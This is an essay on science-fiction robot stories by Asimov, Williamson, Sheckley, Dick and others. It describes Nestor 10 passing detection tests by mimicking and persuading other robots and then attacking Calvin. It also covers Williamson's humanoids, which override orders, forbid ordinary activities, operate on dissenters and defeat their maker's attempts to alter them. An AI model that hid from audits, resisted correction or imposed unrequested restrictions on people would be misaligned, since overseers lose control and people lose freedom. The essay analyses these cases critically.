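Calvin first interviews all sixty-three robots, which takes five hours. She asks each one the same questions in the same friendly voice and records the answers. Bogert then searches the recordings for odd wording or unusual pauses. He works by hand because using the base's computers might give away the secret. He finds nothing. Calvin says a slight irregularity on a graph wouldn't have been enough anyway, since a wrong guess would let Nestor 10 go free.

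She then tests for the missing clause directly. A man sits in the middle of a circle of sixty-three open-fronted cells, with a robot in each. A weight drops towards him, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The sixty-two normal robots have to jump forward to save him, even after they have worked out that he is in no danger, but Nestor 10 is free to stay in his seat. All sixty-three robots jump on each of the ten drops. Bogert had hoped that surprise would slow Nestor 10 on the first drop, but Nestor 10's timings match the others' because robots make voluntary movements as fast as compulsory ones. The test could work only on a robot that wasn't trying to hide, and Nestor 10 was copying his neighbours to avoid being found.

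Calvin then tries to make copying impossible. She has high-voltage cables laid between the robots and the man, and tells the robots that touching the cables will kill them, though a relay will actually cut the current. The normal robots should still run forward, because the First Law outranks their own survival. Nestor 10 has neither a duty nor an order to rescue anyone, so the Third Law should keep him in his chair. When the weight falls, all sixty-three robots stay seated.

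Calvin questions the robots one by one, trying to hide her fury. The twenty-eighth robot, clearly distressed, explains that the cables would have destroyed it before it reached the man. He would have died anyway, and someone else might later come to harm because the robot was no longer there to save them. The others give the same explanation. They had discussed it the night before, after one of them suggested the idea, but none remembers which one.

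Nestor 10's cleverest move is to persuade the other robots, whose First Law he can't alter, that they would die before they could save a man from a falling weight. His argument is a good one, because a robot that dies halfway across the room saves nobody, and the First Law doesn't require a useless gesture. Clarke notes that the Laws themselves don't settle such cases, which depend on how well the robot can analyse a decision. One altered robot therefore keeps sixty-two unaltered ones in their seats while the weight falls, and each of them believes it is following the First Law. Calvin had made this possible by telling them about the cables in advance, which she had to do for the test to mean anything.

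Calvin asks Kallner to house the robots separately, and he refuses. When she again demands that he destroy them all and threatens to go public, he threatens her with prison. Black then reports fresh scratches on the inside of the lock to the ship's compartment holding the robots, and Calvin thinks Nestor 10 means to steal the ship. Bogert has finished a calculation she requested on the altered robots' stability, but he won't let her see it. It shows a very small chance of breakdown in extreme circumstances, which he considers unlikely to arise.

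A side effect of the secrecy saves the investigation. A special model with built-in knowledge of the base's physics might have attracted attention, so the company built the Nestors without it and let the staff teach them on arrival. Because of that teaching, Nestor 10 can tell one kind of radiation from another, while a normal robot of his model can only detect that radiation is present.

For the last test, Calvin herself sits in the chair as the person in danger. Bogert first warns each robot privately that gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger, that they would kill it instantly, and that it may as well stay in its seat. He also casually asks whether it has ever worked with gamma rays, and every robot says no. He wants to ask about wavelengths too, but Calvin forbids it because Nestor 10 could claim ignorance and would then be on his guard. After these interviews, the robots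 may not speak to each other.

When the weight falls, one robot, Nestor 10, gets up, takes two steps and stops. The radiation in the room is harmless infrared, but the normal robots take it for gamma rays and stay seated, following the argument Nestor 10 taught them. He recognises it as infrared, assumes for an instant that the others can too, and starts forward so that he won't be the only one sitting down.

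In every earlier test, Calvin had looked for a robot that failed to act, and Nestor 10 could pass those tests by watching or persuading the other robots. To pass this one, he had to remember what the others didn't know. Even so, if he had hesitated a fraction of a second longer, he would have seen them sitting still, and Calvin would have learned nothing.

Clarke argues that the story shows why robots need to be audited. An audit might have to find problems such as unintended errors in how the Laws were built in, or deliberate trapdoors. He also notes that it is hard to devise a reliable compliance test for a complex military system that must work in hostile surroundings, though at Hyper Base the hostility comes from the robot being tested.

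### What Nestor 10 does to Calvin

Calvin orders Nestor 10 to come to her and shouts for someone to remove the other robots. He approaches slowly, talking in broken sentences. He says that he was told to be lost and must not disobey, and that Black would think him a failure. He says he is "powerful and intelligent", yet a master who is weak and slow has found him. Then his metal arm shoots out to her shoulder, and its weight pushes her down. "No one must find me," he says. Black floods the room with real gamma rays for five seconds, too little to hurt Calvin but enough to destroy the robot, which collapses with one arm across her.

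She is unhurt, and she says afterwards that Nestor 10 didn't exactly attack her but was trying to: "What was left of the First Law was still holding him back." The dropped-weight loophole doesn't explain this, because pushing a woman to the floor is direct action, and the half of the Law that Nestor 10 still has forbids harming her. More likely, each Law pushed on him with a certain strength, as it did on Speedy, and the weakened First Law slowed him but couldn't stop him because it was opposed by an order of maximum urgency.

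The robot's last words give both roboticists some support. He talks about the order, as Bogert would expect, and about his own superiority, as Calvin would. Asimov doesn't show whether the order alone would have been enough. But Bogert was wrong when he told Calvin that the robots were "essentially harmless".

Kallner agrees to destroy the remaining altered robots. He says the base will manage with normal ones or, if necessary, do without robots. Two weeks earlier, he had told Calvin that the base had to either give up robots or change the First Law, and that it had made its choice.

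### Robots that do not know what they are doing

A murderer who can't alter a robot's Laws can lie to it instead. Asimov built his detective novel *The Naked Sun* on this idea. *Astounding* serialised it from October to December 1956, and it came out as a book in 1957, according to the novel's entry on Fandom, a fan-written encyclopedia. The story is set on Solaria, a planet whose small population is spread across huge estates, with thousands of robots to each person. Solarians loathe being in the same room as one another and meet by video. Somebody has beaten the scientist Rikaine Delmarre to death, and the government brings in Elijah Baley, a detective from Earth.

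While Baley is talking by video to the planet's head of security, the man takes a drink, collapses and nearly dies of poison. Only robots had handled the glass. The Solarians think no robot could have poisoned him, but Baley works out how someone could have used two robots to do it. The poisoner tells one robot to add a liquid to a drink as part of an experiment, saying that the liquid is harmless and that nobody will drink the mixture. He then tells a second robot, which doesn't know what was added, to serve the drink.

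Baley concludes that people have been misquoting the First Law, which should say that a robot may do nothing that, "to its knowledge", will harm a human being. This more accurate version is much less reassuring, because the Laws apply to each robot separately and depend on what that robot believes at the time. Solarians have many robots, so a murderer there can divide a killing into steps until no single step looks like part of a killing.

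In the killing of Delmarre, the weapon is a robot's own arm. Investigators found no blunt instrument at the scene, only his unconscious wife, Gladia, and a robot that had broken down. Baley concludes that Jothan Leebig, a roboticist who had been working on robots with detachable limbs, arranged for one of them to hand its arm to Gladia during a violent quarrel with her husband. She hit him with it, and the arm was put back on the robot afterwards, which is why investigators found no weapon. The robot only gave a person an object, and seeing what she did with it ruined its brain. The robot's strength played no part, because the metal arm was heavy enough for anyone to kill with.

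Leebig's larger project is a warship with a positronic brain and no crew. The ship would refuse to fire on people, but Baley sees that it might fire on another ship if it thought that ship was also uncrewed. From a distance, crewed and uncrewed ships look the same. The poisoner had to deceive two robots to poison one man, but a single false statement about the enemy could lead a fleet of these ships to kill thousands of people, even with the First Law working normally in every ship that fired.

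Speedy nearly lets two men die because nobody thought to tell him they were in danger, while Leebig deliberately withholds information from his robots. In both cases the Laws still bind the robots, which lack a fact they need. Making robots suspicious would help only up to a point. A robot that analysed every drink before serving it would stop some poisoners, but one that investigated every order would get little done, and its owners would soon want it made less suspicious.

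Clarke points out that someone could order a robot to be ignorant. In one Asimov story, a man tells a robot not to move, speak or hear until he says its name again, and it sits like a single piece of metal. Asimov doesn't seem to have asked whether the First Law still works in that state. If it doesn't, Clarke argues, an intruder could disable a robot security guard by telling it to wait, then hurt people while it stood by.

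A robot can do damage through ignorance, even when nobody intends any. Clarke cites another story in which a man orders a robot to pull a control bar towards itself "firmly". The robot pulls much harder than a man would, bending the bar and wrecking the mechanism. It knew what the word meant, but not how hard a human being pulls. A robot told to take somebody firmly by the arm would need to know that, and also how much force an arm can stand.

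### Who counts as a human being?

The First Law protects human beings without defining the term. In "Feminine Intuition", a story in Asimov's 1982 collection *The Complete Robot*, an elderly Calvin says this doesn't matter, because the Law means any human being. She tells Bogert that people sort one another into categories and dismiss most of them, whereas "A robot makes no distinction." She has just solved a mystery that he could not. He had questioned the scientists who might have heard a robot speak, but never thought of the truck driver.

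The next story in the same book, "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), undermines that reassurance. In it, the company has spent two centuries failing to persuade people to accept robots on Earth. Its director of research, Keith Harriman, asks a robot, George Ten, to solve the problem. Robots have worked mainly in space, among a few trained staff. On Earth anyone could give them orders, and Clarke quotes the story's question about whether a robot must obey a child, a criminal, or a decent person who doesn't understand what the order will lead to.

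George Ten works on this with an earlier robot of his series, George Nine. Their reasoning, as Clarke reports it, is hard to fault until the end:

1. A robot can't obey everyone equally, so it should obey a person who is "fit by mind, character, and knowledge" to give the order.
2. In judging who is fit, it should ignore "shape and form", as a fair-minded person would.
3. A robot has a mind, a character and a great deal of knowledge. If shape doesn't count, it qualifies as a human being.
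4. Each George therefore recognises the other as human, and as more fit than the rest.

Neither robot has broken a Law or wants to. But a First Law that covers robots no longer gives people priority over them, and a Second Law that favours the fittest requires robots to obey other robots. When a robot can't save everyone in an emergency, the story's rule is to "go by numbers", because weighing people's talent or usefulness would take too long. If robots count as people, a large enough group of them would outweigh a small group of human beings. The Georges have also advised the company to get the public used to robots by starting with simple ones, such as mechanical birds.

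Nobody gets hurt in the story, but in a note in *The Complete Robot* Asimov calls it "clearly a Robot-as-Menace story", the kind he had complained about at the start of his career. He adds that he kept strictly to the Three Laws. The fault lies partly in the rule, which depends on an undefined word, and partly in the company, which asked robots to start judging between people. The robots have enough information, and nobody has lied to them.

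In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot can attack people because its designers have narrowed the definition of "human". Gladia returns to a seemingly deserted Solaria with a ship's captain and R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot who looks human. They meet an overseer called Landaree, another robot in human form. According to Fandom's *R. Landaree*, she accepts as human only people who speak with a genuine Solarian accent. Gladia has one, but the captain and Daneel do not, so Landaree attacks them with a whip that acts on the nerves and then with a blaster. The First Law doesn't stop her because, by her definition, Gladia is the only human present. Fandom also says Landaree was ready to harm Gladia to reach the others, which the accent rule alone can't explain.

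Landaree suddenly stops working before she can kill anyone. Fandom's *Robots and Empire* explains that another robot in the visitors' party had secretly shut her down, though the visitors blame a conflict between her instructions and Gladia's orders. The captain finds the accent rule disturbing and foolish, since a Solarian who mispronounced a word might be the next target. People have used the same test themselves, as in the Book of Judges, where soldiers kill fugitives for saying "sibboleth" instead of "shibboleth".

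Clarke observes that designers could just as easily define a human being by skin colour or height. A narrowed definition is worse than a missing clause in one respect. The altered Nestors endangered everyone near them, including the people who had ordered them, so Hyper Base had its own reason to get rid of them. But a government that leaves only its enemies out of the definition may think it has nothing to fear. The robot would also pass almost any safety test its makers gave it, as long as everyone in the test had the accent it was built to recognise as human.

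The robots in the novel conclude that narrow definitions can lead only to "measureless destruction", and they decide to count every member of *Homo sapiens* as human. That definition would have protected the captain from Landaree, but it wouldn't have helped the crew of a ship that a robot gunner believed to be empty, because even a correct definition doesn't help a robot that can't tell when a human being is there.

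### When the rule has no right answer

Clarke also describes situations in which the robot has the complete First Law, a fair definition of a human being and every relevant fact, and still can't avoid harm. In one, a man threatens to kill himself unless the robot hurts somebody else, so the robot must either injure one person or let another die. In another, someone is fighting off an attacker. The robot can see who started the fight, but the First Law protects both people equally, so it may have to restrain the victim to keep the attacker from getting hurt. A single terrorist threatening a crowd raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

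These failures arise because the Laws rank people above orders and orders above robots, but don't rank one person's injury against another's. Asimov's characters resolve such conflicts in different ways, and Clarke finds their answers inconsistent with each other and with the strict wording of the Laws. Some of their answers allow a robot to do a small harm to prevent a greater one. In the later novels, a robot facing two equally bad choices may lock up completely, and a more advanced model avoids this by choosing one unpredictably and carrying it out.

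## What did other writers expect of strong robots that had no such rules?

Even Asimov's most dangerous robots usually have some form of the First Law. In four stories that other writers published between 1944 and 1957, the machines have no such rule, or have a similar safeguard that doesn't work. The machines are a bulldozer controlled by an alien mind, a self-improving weapon, an android that turns murderous in hot weather, and a robot that does whatever a small boy tells it. In each story, somebody has a chance to stop the machine and doesn't take it.

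### An alien at the controls

The machine in Sturgeon's *Killdozer!* is an ordinary fourteen-ton D-7 bulldozer with no brain. Eight men are using it to build an airfield on an uninhabited Pacific island. Rivera, a young mechanic, drives it into the wall of a ruined building to get stone, and an invisible being rushes out of the hole. It is the last of a race of intelligent electron clouds that arose by accident in an ancient people's machines and turned the machines against that people. The bulldozer throws Rivera off, breaking his back, then attacks the foreman, Tom Jaeger.

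The creature can move the bulldozer's levers, valves and clutches, but it can't make the machine do much that an ordinary bulldozer couldn't. It learns quickly within that limit. When it needs fuel, it digs a pit beside a stack of drums and drives in, so it can puncture a bottom drum, which the weight of the others holds still. Then it backs its tank under the stream of fuel.

Tom closes the throttle to stop the engine, but the creature opens it again. He finally stops the engine by releasing the compression, which a diesel needs to fire. He ties the release lever down with wire, opens the fuel drain and stuffs his shirt into the air intake. But he forgets the small petrol engine that starts the diesel. The bulldozer crawls towards Rivera on that engine, which seizes up twenty feet short of him, but Rivera still dies during the night.

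By now the bulldozer is a wreck, and the creature needs the men to mend its cracked cylinder head. Tom suggests leaving the machine where it is, but Peebles, the senior mechanic, points out that they would have to idle some of their dump trucks. Tom has told the crew only that the engine's governor failed, since he doesn't expect them to believe the rest. He gives in, and they rebuild the engine.

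Tom forbids anyone else to drive the bulldozer, but Peebles still dies when he touches its blade and an impossibly long electric arc leaps from a welding machine to the bulldozer. A few days later, an operator named Dennis ignores the ban because he thinks Tom is hiding evidence of a murder, and the bulldozer crushes him. The others tie Tom up, believing he is the killer, and two more men die when they go to see whether the bulldozer really has no driver. Telling the truth at the start might not have convinced anyone, but Tom's silence gave Dennis a reason to ignore the ban.

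Tom fights back with a 47-ton power shovel, which is much stronger than the bulldozer but dangerous only to whatever its operator aims it at. Sturgeon calls it "profoundly subservient for all its brute power". Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Killdozer Wins 1945 Retro Hugo Award for Best Novella* (2020) compares the alien's possession of the bulldozer to remote operation, or to a pilot wearing a powered exoskeleton. The pilot is the better comparison, because Tom works out that the creature can't leave the machine. He and the shovel's operator, Kelly, destroy the creature by drawing the bulldozer into the surf and discharging the welding machine through it.

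### Weapons that redesign themselves

In Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), people build robots to kill. The Soviet Union has almost won a nuclear war when the American side, fighting as the United Nations (UN), introduces the "claws", small metal spheres with spinning blades that hide in the ash and run at anything warm. Automatic factories deep underground build and repair the claws, and eventually begin to design new ones.

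The claws don't distinguish between armies. A UN soldier is safe only while he wears a wrist tab, whose radiation switches off any claw that comes near. The tab protects its wearer but doesn't change what the claws are built to attack. For a factory trying to build claws that reach more people, it is another defence to overcome, like a bunker lid. The newer types have lead linings, so the tab has no effect on them.

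They also look human. Major Hendricks, walking to the Russian lines for a meeting, lets a thin boy with a teddy bear come along. Russian soldiers shoot the boy, and wheels and relays spill out. The boy is Variety Three. Variety One looks like a wounded soldier on a crutch and begs to be let into bunkers, and nobody has identified Variety Two. Once a single robot is inside a bunker, it opens the door to the rest.

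The survivors can test a suspect only by shooting him and looking for machinery inside. Klaus, one of the soldiers, shoots his comrade Rudi, claiming that Rudi is the missing variety, but the body is flesh and bone. Later Tasso, the woman with them, shoots Klaus, who turns out to be a robot. Hendricks now trusts her and, badly hurt, gives her his one-seat rocket and the signal that will bring it in to the secret base on the Moon, where his government and industry have moved. Then he finds Klaus's type plate, which reads IV, and sees a line of identical Tassos coming towards him over the ash. Before they reach him, he realises that Tasso's bomb was made to destroy other robots, so the varieties have already begun to arm against each other.

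Hendricks's side could have stopped all this, but the soldiers usually defend what it did by saying, "If we hadn't invented them, they would have." Since their side was losing, that is a serious argument for building the claws, but it is a poor one for letting the factories design new claws unsupervised. People stayed away from the factories because the claws were too dangerous to be near, so supervision decreased as the weapons became more dangerous.

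### An android worth keeping

In Alfred Bester's "Fondly Fahrenheit", which Library of America dates to August 1954, the killer is an android that works properly most of the time. Its owner, James Vandaleur, has no skills and lives by renting it out. The android is an artificial worker made of organic tissue, and a "multiple aptitude" model, the most versatile kind. According to Personal Anthology's *'Fondly Fahrenheit' by Alfred Bester*, it loses its mind when the temperature rises above 92.9 degrees Fahrenheit (about 34 degrees Celsius).

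Unlike the claws, Bester's androids have safeguards. Fred's Ramblings' *Alfred Bester, "Fondly Fahrenheit"* (2008) quotes a character who says that makers give them "Prime Directives and Inhibitions" and that every company guarantees they can't kill or destroy property. The post suggests that Asimov's Laws may have been an influence. But early in the story a search party finds a murdered girl and blood that doesn't clot, which only an android could have left. The guarantee didn't prevent the murder, and belief in it makes one of the men doubt the evidence: "Androids can't kill. They're made that way."

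A fault that appears only in heat is also hard to find by testing. An android with this fault will pass a thousand tests at 70 degrees, and its maker still won't know how it behaves at 95. Asimov's Speedy had a fault of this kind, which appeared only when a gas leak coincided with a casual order. But once someone knows about the heat, they can simply keep the android somewhere cool or scrap it.

Vandaleur can't bring himself to scrap the android, because he would soon be penniless. After it kills Dallas Brady in her workshop, Vandaleur looks in, vomits and runs. He raises nine hundred dollars and books a third-class cabin to another world. He beats the android but still takes it with him. *But I Don't Know Which of Us He Is These Days* (2024) reproduces a passage in which two other people also miss a chance to stop the android, when they suspect it but decide not to call the police.

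Bester makes it hard to say where the fault lies. The narrator switches between "I", "he" and "we", sometimes within one sentence, until the reader can't tell the owner from the android. The experts whom Vandaleur consults blame "projection", by which they mean that either the man or the android has passed his madness to the other. Fred's Ramblings objects that projection doesn't mean this in psychology, but the ending depends on something like the experts' idea. Vandaleur acquires a new machine, and it too starts becoming a killer, this time in the cold. One reader of the blog concludes that the madness now comes from Vandaleur. If so, getting rid of the android didn't remove the danger, because Vandaleur, who had lived with it, was still giving the orders.

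### A robot that obeys a child

Slesar's *My Robot* (1957) comes closest to Asimov's "Robbie". Faw-Faw, a metal companion, takes a boy on his lap and tells him *Snow White*. The boy's father, the inventor Emory, has spent twelve years and forty-four experiments on the robot. When the boy, aged seven, attacks Faw-Faw with a hammer, Emory beats his son with a strap, upset by the risk to his life's work.

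Emory and his wife leave for a secret government project, and the boy stays with an aunt and the robot, Faw-Faw. Another child calls the boy an orphan and bloodies his nose. The boy screams for Faw-Faw, then for revenge, and the robot breaks the other child's nose. Faw-Faw is obeying a furious child's orders, and nothing in him ranks another person's safety above them. He hasn't malfunctioned, and nobody has taken him over.

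When Emory hears about the broken nose, he laughs, calls his son "a real Emory" and tells the aunt not to mention it to the boy's mother. He is working on an army of robots, and he takes the injury as a sign that Faw-Faw is a better teacher than he had imagined. The boy's mother calls the machines "robot killers" and begs him to stop. In their last quarrel he slaps her, and the boy, who is watching, calls for revenge again. Slesar doesn't describe what follows. The narrator, now grown up, wonders whether people melted Faw-Faw down to make the bars on his window.

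In both "Robbie" and Slesar's story, a mother fears the robot and her husband reassures her, but the husband is right in "Robbie" and the mother is right in Slesar's story. The robots do the same job, so the difference lies in what their makers built into them. A robot with the First Law would have pulled the fighting boys apart, and it would have had to stop Emory from hitting his wife whether or not anyone called for it.

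### Sorting the causes

The causes matter because a safeguard that removes one of them may do nothing about another. The table sets each against Asimov's First Law.

| Cause of the violence | Story | Would the First Law have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside control | "Killdozer!" | No. The bulldozer has no brain to hold a law, and the creature moves the levers itself. |
| Design for killing | "Second Variety" | Yes, but a claw that couldn't hurt people would be useless as a weapon. |
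| Malfunction that depends on circumstances | "Fondly Fahrenheit" | Only if the Law kept working above 92.9 degrees. |
| Obedience to a violent order | "My Robot" | Yes. The robot would have refused to hit the child. |

Some owners know that their machine has already hurt somebody but keep using it. They belong in a separate category because their choice prolongs the violence rather than starting it. Vandaleur keeps his android for the rent it brings in, and Emory keeps Faw-Faw because his employer wants a robot that can hurt people. Tom Jaeger is more sympathetic. He gains nothing personally from the repair and argues against it, but he has a runway to finish and equipment standing idle. In all three cases, more people suffer because the machine goes back to work.

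This makes the first injury the best opportunity to prevent the rest, whatever caused it. Tom could leave a wrecked bulldozer on a hill without understanding electron clouds. That opportunity is lost when the customer wants violence, because an accident report won't make anyone switch the machine off. Killing was the job of the claws that Dick's soldiers used, so every death looked like proof that they worked. Emory likewise sees a broken nose as a good result.

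### Did the atomic bomb bring back the dangerous robot?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction argues that the atomic bomb "provoked a new suspicion of technology" after 1945 and made writers warier of robots again. It cites two notable stories of menacing robots from 1947: Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" and Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ...", the second about robots that protect people too thoroughly. It also lists six works from 1952 to 1957 in which robots kill or try to kill people, including "Second Variety" and Asimov's *The Naked Sun*. It says the anxiety faded in the late 1950s and humour returned.

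"Killdozer!" doesn't fit this account because, according to Inventaire's *Killdozer!*, it came out in *Astounding* in November 1944, nine months before Hiroshima. Sturgeon later revised it, but SF Magazines' *Astounding Science-Fiction v34n03, November 1944* describes the ancient war as part of the magazine version. The encyclopedia's own entry gives older examples. In Abner J. Gelula's "Automaton" (1931), the robot lusts after its maker's daughter and has to be destroyed. In Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934), the robot conquers the world and plans to remake people in its own image.

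Dark Worlds Quarterly finds that magazines for younger readers kept printing killer-robot stories through the 1940s and 1950s, while John W. Campbell's *Astounding* turned to other kinds of robot. The survey also reports that about ninety per cent of the robot stories in anthologies come from Campbell's magazine. Readers who know the early 1940s mainly from anthologies will therefore have met mostly the robots he liked, and the change after the war will seem sharper to them than it was.

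New magazines may also explain part of the change. Four of the encyclopedia's six murderous examples appeared in magazines founded after the war, where writers could sell grim stories that didn't suit Campbell. But the other two, both from 1947, appeared in *Astounding*, which Campbell still edited, so new markets can't be the whole explanation.

The bomb did change the details. Dick's claws come from factories that once made atomic projectiles, and Emory's secret project, with its cramped quarters and restricted lives, resembles the wartime laboratories that built the bomb. The clearest case is Sturgeon's revision of his ending. Wikipedia's *Killdozer! (short story)* summarises the original, in which bombs fall on the island and the survivors can attribute the deaths to enemy action. In the version he prepared for a 1959 collection, an experimental missile with a faulty control system hits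 the camp. The evidence disappears in both endings, but the later one adds a second machine out of control, this time because its designers made a mistake.

Hiroshima probably made such stories more common and more respectable, though it didn't give writers the idea. Measuring the effect would require yearly story counts, which neither the encyclopedia nor Dark Worlds Quarterly provides.

### Would a manufacturer install a safeguard?

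Asimov assumes that a robot company has a strong commercial reason to make its products safe, because a frightened public could get robots banned. Even in "Little Lost Robot", the company weakens the First Law only under government pressure.

In Dick's and Slesar's stories, the customer is instead an army at war, which wants machines that kill and will pay for protection only for its own soldiers. Emory has no frightened public to reassure, because his project is secret and the only critic he hears from is his wife. By the end of "Second Variety", there is no manufacturer left to persuade, because the factories design the weapons themselves.

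Bester, like Asimov, assumes that manufacturers will build safeguards into their androids, but the android in his story still commits murder. Every company in the story installs inhibitions and guarantees them, presumably for the commercial reasons Asimov had in mind, but its interest ends with the sale. Vandaleur, the android's owner, is best placed to notice that the safeguard has failed, but he lives on what the android earns and would lose the most by reporting it.

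## How could robots that prevent injury become a danger themselves?

The android in Bester's "Fondly Fahrenheit" kills people because its safeguard fails. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands," published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, the robots' safeguard always works, and they make people miserable. The robots, called humanoids, follow a single rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

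According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, this directive makes the same basic points as Asimov's Three Laws in far fewer words. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, treats the story as a reply to Asimov. He says that Williamson looked at Asimov's helpful robots from a different angle rather than returning to the hostile robot. The duty to guard people works like the inaction clause in Asimov's First Law, and Williamson asks what people could still do if robots could step in everywhere.

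### What the humanoids forbid

The story, reprinted in Moskowitz's *Doorway Into Time*, follows Underhill, a small-town businessman who sells clumsy household androids. One afternoon he finds a new shop with no human staff, selling small, black, graceful robots. One central brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all. The robots offer every home a free trial and ask the owners to sign over their property in return for complete service.

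The takeover is quick and polite. After a humanoid cooks the best dinner Underhill can remember, his wife, Aurora, won't send the machine away. Humanoids are soon serving in the drugstore, directing traffic and working at the bank, and the bank forces Underhill into bankruptcy. Nobody has hurt him, and he still has his house and car.

The humanoids then forbid people to drive because they consider it too dangerous. They rebuild the house with doors and windows that only they can open, and with bath taps that Underhill can't turn, in case somebody tries to drown. They take his tools, Aurora's needles and kitchen knives, and their son's football and skates. The boy may have only soft plastic building blocks, because wooden ones are too hard and might splinter. Aurora turns to novels, but the humanoids remove them because they deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. They also forbid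 her sweets, on the grounds that the slightest excess weight shortens life.

A little arithmetic, which is not in the story, shows why the list never stops growing. Suppose each activity a person might take up has a probability *p* of causing an injury of severity *s*. The expected harm from everything the person is allowed to do is

*H* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + *p*₃*s*₃ + …

No term in *H* can be negative, so *H* is smallest when the person isn't allowed to do anything. If football has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an injury of severity 50, it adds 0.5 to the total. A parent might value the boy's enjoyment at 5 and let him play. A guardian that counts only harm will ban football, and will also ban sweets even if they add only 0.001.

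The humanoids say they also exist to make people happy, which should be a reason to allow football, but they have another way to make people happy.

### What happens to people who resist

Underhill's lodger, an ill old man named Sledge, tells him that he invented the humanoids and has spent nearly fifty years running from them. When Sledge lived among them on Wing IV, a stranger broke into his office, screamed that he had come to set men free, and shot at Sledge. The humanoids overpowered the man and took him to an operating room. When Sledge next saw him, the man had a silly grin, could not remember the attack and kept whispering that he liked the humanoids.

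Sledge had assumed that nearly everyone was grateful, but the humanoids told him that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis before they could be happy under the Directive. He toured the planet and found people idle and closely watched. The humanoids had banned most active sports, along with all scientific research, because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They had also put anything that could be used for suicide out of reach. The humanoids caused despair even where they prohibited nothing. Underhill's daughter, who wanted to be a great musician, is free to play the violin but gives it up because the humanoids will always play better.

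A humanoid assures Underhill that it can't injure anyone "unless to prevent greater injury to another". Brain surgery seems to break that rule, but by the humanoids' own measures it isn't an injury, because the patient ends up safer and more cheerful. Surgery also ruins the evidence that might have shown them their mistake. At the end of the story, a humanoid driving Underhill home asks whether he is unwell. He has just seen what an unhappy answer leads to, so he says he is perfectly happy and it won't have to operate on him.

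In practice, the humanoids rank protecting people above obeying them, as Asimov's Laws do, although the Directive gives neither duty priority. Aberystwyth University describes them as taking their mission literally. This is partly right, since Sledge says he never meant the Directive "to be applied so thoroughly". But the Directive also tells them to obey, and they disobey people constantly.

### Why their maker cannot stop them

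Sledge had good reasons for building the central brain to protect its Directive from all human meddling. One of his discoveries had led to weapons that destroyed most life on Wing IV. He then tried to design robots that nobody could ever use for war or crime, while politicians and military adventurers pressed him for unrestricted ones to loot other planets.

He did give himself an exemption, which barred the humanoids from touching him, entering the place where he was or interfering with his freedom unless he asked. But he ranked it below the Directive, so when he went to alter the brain's relays, the humanoids ignored it, overpowered him and sent him away. He returned three times with weapons, and their patrol ships stopped him each time.

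In the rooms above Underhill's garage, Sledge is building a device to destroy Wing IV from 109 light-years away. Underhill makes parts for it with tools the two men retrieve from the humanoids' rubbish pile. When they switch it on, nothing happens. A humanoid breaks the lock and explains that it has always known about the project. The humanoids let the men finish because they wanted the device as a source of power. They had also learned how to shield the brain by studying a screen the gunman wore, so each rebellion has made the next one harder.

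Sledge collapses, and the humanoid does nothing, because his exemption forbids it to help or hinder him. He gives up the exemption. Underhill finds him in hospital the next day with bandages on the back of his head. A humanoid says that surgeons have removed a tumour that made Sledge imagine he had created the humanoids. Sledge remarks that whoever did design them, "they're pretty wonderful".

### What Williamson said about the story

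In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson gives two origins for "With Folded Hands". One was the atomic bomb, which left a general feeling that technology made with the best intentions might end in disaster. The other was an unfinished story about an astronaut whose robot companion could survive heat, cold and radiation that would kill a man. From this he drew the theme he wrote in his notes, that the perfect machine would prove "perfectly destructive".

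The second origin occurred to him only much later, when he reread the story. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, in a house with curtains for doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, and kept him in a crib long after he needed to be crawling. He knew she meant well, and he couldn't hate people he loved, so he felt trapped. He told McCaffery this left him with a deep distrust of "benevolent protection". He was speaking about forty years after writing the story and had been through psychoanalysis, so his account is as much interpretation as memory. Still, his childhood fits Aurora's sweets better than the bomb does.

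Williamson wrote a sequel, *The Humanoids*, and planned to end it with people whom the humanoids have brainwashed into believing they are happy. Campbell had suggested adding psychic powers, and the published ending was ambiguous. Williamson recalled that about fifty newspapers reviewed the book and no two interpreted it the same way. Some of that was due to his own muddle, but the subject is also difficult because people altered to be content will say they are happy, just as contented people do.

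### Machines that keep finding more murders

The humanoids protect people from every kind of harm, while the flying machines in Sheckley's *Watchbird* (1953) are meant only to prevent murder. In the story, scientists have found that people about to commit murder give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions. A watchbird detects these and knocks the person down with an electric shock. But some killers show no such signs, so the first design could stop only about 70 per cent of murders. The manufacturers add learning circuits to catch the rest.

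Macintyre, an engineer, lists what his company has built into each bird:

1. Its purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Most murderers give off detectable chemical and electrical signs.
4. Some murderers do not.
5. The bird can detect these others by using whatever it learns about acts that fit the definition.

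He calls this foolproof. It nearly is with only the first three conditions, because the birds then respond only to the signs of a human murderer, so the sloppy definition hardly matters. The last two conditions let the birds act on the definition itself. To catch the remaining 30 per cent of murderers, the manufacturers removed the restriction that had kept the watchbirds aimed at murderers.

At first, violent crime falls by half and then by half again. A watchbird even kills a hired gunman who feels nothing as he takes aim. Then one knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Others stop an execution, a farmer whipping his horse, and a surgeon, whose patient dies. The birds share everything they learn, so when one counts a new kind of act as murder, they all do at once. One shocks an old man for trying to swat a fly with a newspaper, and his heart stops. The birds stop drivers from switching off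 their engines and farmers from ploughing, because they now count cars and the Earth as living organisms. Famine follows, but the watchbirds ignore starvation because nobody has committed a violent act.

Gelsen, who owns one of the factories, says that nobody could write the conditions properly without knowing exactly what murder is and why it happens, and that people who knew that wouldn't need watchbirds. Macintyre thinks the birds only needed to be told that some things that look like murder are not. He is more right than the story suggests, because replacing "living organism" with "human being" in the definition would have spared the slaughterhouse worker, the fishermen, the drivers and the farmers. The change would not have helped the surgeon, who does cut into a human being, or the executioner, whose work many people call murder, and Gelsen's objection fits those two cases well.

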